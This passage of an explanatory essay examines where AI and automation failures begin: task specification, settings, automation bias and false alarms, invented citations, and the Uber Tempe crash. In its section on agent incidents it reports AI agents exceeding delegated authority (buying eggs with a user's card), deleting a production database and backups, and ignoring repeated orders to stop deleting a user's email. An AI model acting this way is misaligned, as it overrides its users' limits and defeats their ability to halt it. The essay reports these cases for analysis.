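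Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling them they could adjust the setting, but most stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of Claude's desktop version and of Cowork, a related product, could not change the default.

The company had changed the setting without retraining the model, so neither new training data nor a new target can explain the complaints. Two later changes also made the product worse that spring. From 26 March, a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Complaints about the effort setting had begun before either change, which makes the default a convincing cause of at least some of them. But the company gives no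 count of failed tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Several weeks of internal testing had found no sign of harm from the instruction to keep answers short. When engineers later removed lines of the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every such change and to release riskier ones gradually.

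The objection about accidents is partly right. Most of the careful experiments on settings concern estimates and rankings, and the harm from Claude Code's default was presumably poorer code and wasted time. Amsterdam's welfare model is a mixed case, because its threshold was probably too low but its labels were also doubtful. The most obvious example of physical harm is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber had designed the car's software to delay its braking response.

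Settings also take far less work to change than data. Anthropic could restore a default in a single update, whereas correcting the labels in RVL-CDIP meant reviewing 400,000 pages. If the factory's system starts to miss breakdowns, the engineer can check the threshold in an hour, so it makes sense to look there first, even if the fault turns out to be in the night shift's log.

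## The view that failures begin with operators misreading results

Even if the factory has chosen a sensible target, cleaned up the night shift's log and set its alarm threshold according to the costs, an engineer can still misread an alarm. Human-factors researchers think many failures begin here. They also think these mistakes are predictable, because the same conditions lead people to trust a machine too much or to ignore it, and designers often create those conditions.

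### Over-trust and neglect

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She noted that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also get worse at taking over, because skills fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

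Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse". They used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, and thought false alarms were a common cause of it. "Abuse" meant designers and managers automating a task without regard for how people will perform alongside the machine.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of experiments by Parasuraman and Manzey, divides automation bias into errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice. Both experts and beginners made both kinds of error. Parasuraman and Manzey trace the problem largely to attention, since people with several things to do look less often at whatever the machine seems to be handling. For example, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated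 flight. When a usually reliable automated aid failed to flag certain events, students responded correctly to about 59% of them. Students without an aid responded correctly to about 97% of the same events.

A fatal Tesla crash shows the same habit outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a truck crossing the highway.

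Chatbots may encourage the same withdrawal. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

### Why most alarms can be false

In the factory, 100 of the year's 10,000 pump-weeks end in a breakdown. Suppose the system flags 80% of those weeks and 5% of the healthy ones.

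| | Breakdown follows | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 14%. An engineer who has heard that the system "catches 80% of breakdowns" may well think each alarm has an 80% chance of being correct. She would be confusing the share of breakdowns that set off an alarm with the share of alarms that precede a breakdown.

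The two differ because breakdowns are rare. Let $d$ be the base rate, which is the share of all weeks that end in a breakdown, $h$ the share of breakdowns flagged, and $f$ the share of healthy weeks flagged. Then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + f\,(1-d)}$$

Catching every breakdown would raise the value only from 14% to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 24%. If the factory used the system only on worn pumps, of which one in ten breaks down each week, the value would be 64% with the same $h$ and $f$.

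Trained people make this mistake. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) described to 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrongly positive for 5% of healthy people, then asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it. The most common answer was 95%.

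Counts make the problem easier. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people similar problems either as percentages or as natural frequencies, which are counts like those in the table. People reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with counts. When the two researchers later tested 48 doctors on diagnostic problems, the figures were 10% and 46%. The 80% applies to breakdowns and the 5% to healthy weeks, so the reader has to weight each by the size of its group before comparing them. The counts 80 and 495 already include the base rate.

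Counts help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled the results of 35 articles and found that about 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with about 4% with probabilities. A display should therefore calculate the answer and show the engineer that about one in seven alarms like this one is right.

### Misread scores, silence and averages

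An operator can mistake a score for a probability. If the builders counted each breakdown 99 times in training, a pump with a score of 80% has a true weekly risk of about 4%. That risk may still justify an inspection, but an engineer who expects four out of five such pumps to fail will soon stop trusting the system.

The absence of an alarm is also easy to misread. A pump without an alarm has about a 0.2% chance of breaking down that week, compared with 1% for pumps in general, so the absence of an alarm is useful evidence. But 20 of the year's 100 breakdowns come without one. Suppose the engineer used to catch 30% of all breakdowns by walking round and listening to the bearings. If she is equally good at catching the ones the system misses, her rounds would catch about six of those 20, and she would miss all six if she stopped. Many displays also show a pump with a dead sensor the same way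 as a healthy one.

An average can hide poor performance on part of the data. For example, ten of the 200 pumps might be a new, quieter make that accounts for five of the 100 breakdowns. If the system catches 79 of the 95 breakdowns among the old pumps and one of the five among the new ones, its overall rate is the advertised 80%, but an engineer who relies on that figure for a new pump is using a system that catches only 20% of that make's breakdowns.

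Fluent writing looks as if someone has checked it. Readers take footnotes as a sign of care because a human author has usually done some work to find them, but a language model can produce them without that work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a report that the consultancy Deloitte prepared for an Australian government department for A$440,000. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found the errors only after publication.

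### Alarm fatigue

At 575 alarms a year, the engineer gets 11 or 12 a week, and one or two of them are real. The problem is worse in hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85 to 99 percent of alarm signals from medical devices needed no clinical response. Staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day turn the volume down or stop noticing them.

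Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people in their experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If the engineer does the same and can't tell good alarms from bad ones, she will inspect 14% of the 575 alarms, or about 80. The factory will then find and prevent about 11 of the 80 breakdowns the system flagged.

Her reaction is natural but expensive. At the earlier costs of 1 unit for a false alarm and 30 for a missed breakdown, inspecting every alarm would waste 495 units and save 2,400. The cost formula for the threshold assumed that somebody acts on every alarm, and the best threshold changes if people don't. Suppose a higher threshold gives 60 true alarms and 140 false ones, so that 30% are right. An engineer who responds to 30% of all these alarms will prevent 18 breakdowns, so more breakdowns can be prevented even though the model flags fewer of them.

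### Arrests after a face match

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours (Hill, 2020, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, New York Times). Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to Williams's old driving licence photograph. The document reporting the match stated that it was only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. Police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked Williams.

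Tiny error rates add up over a large search, as in the ACLU's test of Rekognition. Suppose the police search a million photographs for a thief, using software that wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. It will wrongly match about ten innocent people. Even if it also finds the thief's photograph, any one match has only about a one in 11 chance of being right.

The photo line-up is not independent of the face match, because the software has already selected someone who resembles the thief. A witness is likely to pick that person whether or not he is guilty. A 2024 legal settlement bars Detroit's police from arresting people based only on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one.

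The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches, and that police had often skipped basic checks such as confirming alibis. Nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests, so these cases show how police misread matches but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. That count, from 17 November 2026, comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business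 school HEC Paris.

The trend is less clear than the total. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the problem as accelerating, because the database has 574 American cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for all of 2025. But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. Neither figure measures how often people fall for invented citations. The database covers legal decisions, as Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, so it omits fakes that no one noticed.

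Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a judgment, but some involve professionals who know how and fail to check. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

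A senior crown prosecutor also cited a case that did not exist. The reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the Guardian, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A person can evidently pick up a fabricated source without meaning to use a chatbot, which makes it easier to mistake the source for an ordinary search result.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

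In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely.

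They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo, and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. The analyst had then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to trusting. A raw chatbot answer might have prompted someone to ask where the claim came from, but the reformatting hid its origin.

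The analyst mistook a generated answer for a finding, while the officers assumed from its familiar layout that someone had verified it. Some intelligence officials blamed working conditions. According to The Indian Express article *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, they told CNN that rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce information faster, and that there was no single set of guidelines for using it.

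These accounts all rely on CNN and its four anonymous sources, so the evidence is weaker than the amount of coverage suggests. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. If the account is right, a person caught the error, but only after the operation had begun to move.

### Managers and developers who misread tests

Managers can make the same mistakes before the first alarm. Suppose a supplier tests its pump system on 100 weeks that ended in breakdowns and 100 healthy ones, because a sample with few breakdowns would be uninformative. The system raises 80 true alarms and five false ones, and the supplier truthfully reports that 94% of alarms were correct. In the factory, 14% of the same system's alarms will be correct. A manager who hires staff based on the 94% figure will have far too few people to inspect 575 alarms, and the engineer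 will start skipping them.

A test without failures also invites misreading. If a system fails in a share $q$ of weeks, independently from week to week, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ weeks is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $n = 60$, this is about 4.6%. So 60 quiet weeks are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below about 5%, but they do little to distinguish 3% from zero. A 3% rate could still mean six pumps a week.

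Developers also have to ask what problems a test could have detected. Anthropic failed to do this when it instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short. It concluded that nothing was wrong because its tests had found nothing.

### Does "operator error" blame the victim?

Critics object that this view excuses designers. If a company floods an engineer with false alarms and she misses a real one, calling the result operator error blames the person who had the least power to prevent it.

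Most human-factors researchers agree with that complaint. Bainbridge built it into her argument, as did Parasuraman and Riley. By "misreading" they mean an error that the display and workload make likely. The substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise, is one way to separate a personal lapse from a design fault. Investigators ask whether another competent person in the same position, with the same information, would probably have done the same, in which case replacing the operator won't help.

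Wang, Zhu and colleagues offer evidence from software agents, AI systems that take actions for a user as well as answering questions. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure between people and agents. They think that what a person can know, see, stop or undo depends heavily on the agent's setup, not just on the model inside it.

In the largest type, with 261 incidents, agents went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. One journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card. Some other types do involve a misled reader. In 224 incidents, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. An incident can belong to several types.

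In 60 incidents the user could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, which the classification lists under failed attempts to intervene, a director of AI alignment at Meta correctly understood that an agent was deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and shut it down, and by then it had deleted more than 200 messages.

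These incidents count against the idea that failures usually begin with operators misreading results, at least when the system acts by itself. They can't be used to rank the causes reliably, because the databases contain only incidents that became public, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn against using the counts to measure how common each failure is.

Design doesn't excuse everything, though. The barrister in the oil case could have looked up the ruling before relying on it, and checking authorities is part of the job. Whether he deserves blame is a separate question from how to prevent similar errors. If hundreds of people make the same mistake with the same tools, changing what the tools show them will probably prevent more errors than reprimanding them one at a time.

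### Better displays and better training

An alarm could show the engineer more than "pump 12: 80%". For example, it could read "Of 100 past alarms like this, 14 came before a breakdown. We have few records for this make of pump." A grey light could mark a pump whose sensor has stopped reporting, so that nobody takes missing data as a sign that the pump is healthy.

Alarms can also come in grades. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed "likelihood alarm displays", which show how probable the danger is instead of just switching on. The factory might divide its 575 alarms into 100 urgent ones, of which 50 are right, and 475 milder ones, of which 30 are right. The engineer would learn that urgent alarms deserve an immediate response, and she could check the others on her normal rounds. This works only if the scores can separate the two groups, and she could still start to ignore the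 milder alarms.

For generated text, the most useful addition is a link from each claim to the original source. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, builds free tools that check AI's legal work against court records. Legal Reader reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in court filings and found that 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% misdescribed real cases. Software can look up a case and search it for a quotation, so in principle it could catch nearly three quarters of these errors, but somebody has to read the judgment to catch the misdescriptions. An intelligence report could similarly carry a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and the note would have to be kept when the report was reformatted.

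Training has a mixed record. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, so a memo telling staff to "always verify" is unlikely to prevent it. Teaching people to work with counts seems more effective. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught students in under two hours to turn probability problems into natural frequencies, and the students could still do it weeks later.

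Letting people experience failures may also help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely. This was a small laboratory study, but the exercise is easy to copy. The factory could disconnect a sensor during a drill and measure how long it takes anyone to notice that the pump's signal is missing.

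## Whether one cause can be singled out

System-safety researchers think failures come from the way the parts of a system interact, and that a "root cause" mostly reflects where the investigator stopped looking for further causes. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask which cause is most common, even though people with a limited safety budget want to know where to spend most of it.

### The case for a root cause and the case against

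People who look for root causes can point to successes. A new target removed most of the racial gap in the health-cost software, and Anthropic could undo one harmful change to Claude Code by restoring a default. In both cases the developers could change one element and leave the rest alone. People who look for root causes can also argue that a team told "everything contributed" won't know what to fix first.

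The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the opposing view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which opens with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought two properties make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system with both, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device creates new interactions.

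Leveson rejects Perrow's pessimism but agrees with him about root causes. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators set limits for managers, managers for engineers, and engineers for the machine. An investigator should ask why each limit failed to hold. She also argues that the starting point of any chain of events is arbitrary. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had observed that investigators tend to stop looking when they reach a familiar cause or one they know how to fix.

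Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning makes interactions more likely. A learned model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter the weight of every other. They sum this up as "changing anything changes everything". They also warn that a threshold chosen by hand may no longer suit a model after retraining.

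The factory could run into this even after a good repair. Suppose it uses the higher threshold that gave 200 alarms a year, 30% of them right, and let the engineer prevent 18 breakdowns. The managers then persuade the night shift to log its breakdowns. Retrained on more breakdowns, the model gives higher scores, so the same threshold now produces 575 alarms a year, of which only 14% are right. The engineer again matches her response to that rate and prevents 11 breakdowns. The factory now has more stoppages than before, although the data improved, the threshold stayed the same, and the engineer trusted the alarms as much as their accuracy justified.

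Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply Perrow's theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They recommend examining the properties of a system that make accidents likely, such as tight coupling, instead of searching for a root cause. By that standard the pump factory is fairly forgiving, because days can pass between an alarm and a breakdown and people can catch faults one at a time. In a self-driving car, people may have about a second to catch a fault.

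### When the commonest fault deserves the most effort

The two positions make different assumptions about how faults produce failures. Suppose first that each fault is enough to cause a failure by itself. The factory's managers can then decide where to spend money by counting the failures each fault causes. If their system misses 20 breakdowns a year, 12 because of dead sensors, 5 because of bad labels and 3 because the threshold is too high, they should start with the sensors.

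Now suppose that a failure requires two things to go wrong together. As before, the system misses 20% of the year's 100 breakdowns, and the engineer on her rounds misses 70% of those. If her misses are independent of the system's, the number that nobody catches is

$$100 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 14$$

Halving either the system's misses or the engineer's would reduce this to 7, even though the engineer misses a far higher share. When a failure requires several faults at once, the managers should spend their budget on whichever fault is cheapest to halve, whether or not it is the most common.

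The faults may also share a cause. If the factory is short of staff, technicians might neglect the sensors on the same remote pumps that the engineer skips on her rounds. In the worst case, she would miss every breakdown that the system missed, and the number would rise from 14 to 20. Hiring another technician could then help more than any repair to the model. System-safety researchers pay particular attention to such shared conditions, which a list of separate causes tends to leave out.

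### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

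The car was a hybrid system in the sense used here. Its software combined readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". Written rules then gave the object a likely goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and its recent positions.

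Three of these rules worked badly together. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and had to start tracking it again.

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows what the software made of her after that.

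| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
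| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software changed her label, it erased the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for the software to track her again, its rules predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted her path from her movement alone, even though it had no "crossing the road" goal to assign to her.

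The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second at this point, so that the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding set limits on how hard the car braked and how quickly the braking increased. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. It was not designed to use maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

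The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking there. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's status, but its records contained no interaction near the time of the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

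Volvo had built collision warning and automatic braking into the car, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes were not able to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, but its software did not allow for jaywalking.

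### What would have saved her

Supporters of each of the four views can find some support in these facts. The missing goal for jaywalkers is a flaw in the task specification, since nobody had required the software to predict that people cross roads where they shouldn't. The delay, the braking limits and the disabled Volvo system are settings. The operator's distraction fits the human-factors view, though she didn't misread an output, because the system showed her almost nothing until it was too late. She had stopped watching a machine that usually worked, which is a form of automation bias.

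The evidence about training data is weakest. The changing labels suggest that the data included few examples of people walking bicycles across dark roads, but this is a guess. A hand-written rule discarded an object's history each time its label changed, and more examples would not have removed that rule.

Correcting the operator's inattention alone might have saved Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car was about 350 feet away when the radar first detected Herzberg, and the operator had a clear line of sight. At 45 miles per hour, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the road allows needs about 205 feet to stop. A police officer later saw a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet away on the same road, but the officer was driving at only 5 miles per hour and knew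 what to look for.

Volvo simulated what its own braking system would have done, with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of them, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber simulated the crash with revised software from September 2018. The software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the crash. But Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for jaywalking and stop delaying its braking, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Both companies also had an interest in the results of their simulations.

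The one-second delay, which looks like the most obvious single mistake, was dangerous because of two other rules, and removing it alone would have done little. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. At the hardest braking the road allowed, it needed about 21 metres to stop, so immediate full braking might have stopped it just in time or at least made the impact much slower. But Uber's limits ruled out full braking, and the software did not brake hard when it could not avoid a collision within those limits. Without the delay, the software would have sounded the alert and begun its gentle slowdown one second earlier.

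At least three changes could each have saved her on their own: an attentive operator, a working Volvo system or better path prediction. By the usual test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. All three failures meet that test, so it can't be used to single out one as "the" cause.

The law requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

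Someone who wants a single root cause could reasonably choose Uber's safety culture, because it helps explain the unwatched operator, the lack of a second person and the missing backup. But Leveson's objection applies here too. Uber could neglect safety partly because Arizona let it, and the facts don't require an investigator to stop at the company instead of tracing the cause back to the state.

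### Where published classifications put the four causes

Researchers who classify AI failures have to decide where to stop tracing the causes of each one, and they make different choices. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, sorts the failures of systems that don't work into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and communication failures. A wrong task belongs in the first group if no model could do it, as with predicting criminality from faces. Most bad data and settings count as engineering failures, and distribution shift mainly causes trouble after deployment. Misread results come closest to communication failures, but in that group Raji and colleagues mainly criticise the people who overstate what a product can do, not those who believe them.

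Chanda and Banerjee, in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (2022), look for things that people left out or did wrongly in a system's inputs, processing and outputs. Poor data belongs with the inputs, most bad settings with the processing, and misread results with the outputs. A wrong task has no obvious place, because every step can follow the specification and still serve the wrong purpose. The scheme still helps an investigator trace how an error passed from one stage to the next, which a single label can't do.

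*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes each failure along several dimensions, such as its consequences, whether anyone intended it, how preventable it was and the stage of the product's life at which it entered. The four causes fall at different stages, so they fit this scheme, but the same stage can include both a bad label and a badly chosen hyperparameter.

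The apparent cause of a well-documented case can depend on the classification scheme, so counts of cases by cause partly reflect the scheme used. MITRE classified the health-cost software under training data, not under the choice of target. The New York lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented cases seem to have misread an output, but *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists the case under "safety and compliance" because nothing in the process checked the citations before the lawyers used them. Bajaj acknowledges that the mechanism was the model's tendency to invent things, but chose the label based on the consequence.

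### Counting by interview

For the widely quoted report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, interviewed 65 people who had built models in industry or academia. They grouped the industry answers into five causes of failure: leaders, technical staff, data problems, too little investment in infrastructure, and technology that was not ready for the job.

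News reports on this study often cite an 80% failure rate for AI projects, twice the rate for other technology projects. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear that RAND took that figure from other research. RAND's 65 interviews could not have produced it, because they were about why projects fail and did not include a count of the projects that succeeded.

The headings suggest that failures begin with the wrong task, since leaders usually decide what a project is for. But Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most interviewees were engineers who were not managers, which may have biased the answers towards blaming leadership. Executives might well have put more of the blame on engineers.

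The groups also overlap. Under leadership failures, RAND notes that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning data. A data-quality researcher would call the result a data failure, and both descriptions are right, because the leaders' decision produced the poor records. RAND has no separate heading for operators who misread a finished system, partly because it studied projects that fail to deliver, many of which never have operators.

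### Silent failures

Operators and developers can only report a failure that somebody has noticed. Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where the measurements look normal while the system is failing, as with the night shift's unlogged breakdowns.

Bajaj distinguishes two kinds of blindness by whether the problem could be detected from existing signals. If the factory records when each sensor last reported but nobody has set up a warning for dead ones, adding the warning solves the problem. If nobody records the night shift's breakdowns, no analysis of existing records will find them, and someone has to start recording them.

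To estimate how common silent failures are, Bajaj assembled 50 incidents. The paper's summary describes all of them as real, but only 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulators and the press. The other 14 are composites that Bajaj built from patterns in anonymised company failures. Nineteen of the 36 public incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

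Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the 53% share of silent failures would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Five of the silent cases were failures of evaluation, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also counts the British Post Office's Horizon scandal as an AI failure, although Horizon was conventional accounting software with no learned model.

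Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, and a second engineer then checked 20 of them and agreed on all 20. This agreement shows that two people in the field can apply the six categories in the same way, but not that the categories identify causes or that an incident has only one cause.

The sample is more useful for showing which failures people notice. Infrastructure failures, such as servers running out of memory, had a median detection time of 2 hours, compared with 30 days for evaluation failures. A company's incident log will therefore tend to list many crashed servers and few bad labels, whatever their true proportions. Public incidents have a different bias, since cases usually reach a court or a newspaper only after they have hurt someone.

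### Coding 1,196 failures of software agents

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) covers a much larger set of failures, in systems where a language model plans a task, calls other software to carry it out and adjusts as results come in. The study identified 1,196 separate failures from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes that described qualifying failures on GitHub, a website where developers share code and discuss bugs.

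They attributed 618 episodes (51.7%) to the agent, for instance because it sent a wrong argument to a tool, and 568 (47.5%) to outside conditions, such as a service that was down. They classed only ten (0.8%) as "mixed". This seems to be strong evidence against the system-safety view, which predicts that many failures would involve both the agent and its surroundings.

However, the method explains much of the result. Before anyone assigned a category, a language model had split each report into episodes with one fault each, and people had checked the boundaries. If a service returned garbled data and the agent then failed to check it, the split could turn one interaction into two single-cause episodes. The coders also had to give each episode one main stage and one main capability, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. Of the 467 sources, 301 (64%) produced more than one episode. Those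 faults need not have interacted, since a long discussion can cover several unrelated bugs. The true share of interactions could therefore be almost anywhere between the reported figure and 64%.

Which cause appears most common also depends on where researchers look for failures. For comparison with the GitHub episodes, Li and colleagues coded 397 failures from the research literature. About 77% of the GitHub episodes occurred while the agent was carrying out a task, compared with 31% of those from the literature. Planning failures made up 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in the literature. A failed call to an outside service leaves an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan may leave no trace. Li and colleagues warn that neither set of percentages measures how common these failures are in use.

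Attributing failures to a cause was harder than a reader might guess from the percentages. The researchers measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Early attempts scored about 0.3 to 0.4. After the team clarified the rules, two people independently coded 150 GitHub episodes and reached 0.71 on whether the agent or something else was responsible, and 0.65 on the type of failure.

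This study still gives some support for singling out one cause. In a sample of 50 episodes from the largest group, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of these were labeled as failures outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten there. The other seven were labeled as agent failures, and developers fixed four of them inside the agent. So a single label can help people find a useful place to make a repair, even if other repairs would also have worked. Seventeen cases are too few to show how often this happens.

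### Who takes the blame

People also look for a single cause because they want someone to answer for the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the person can protect the technology and the company behind it.

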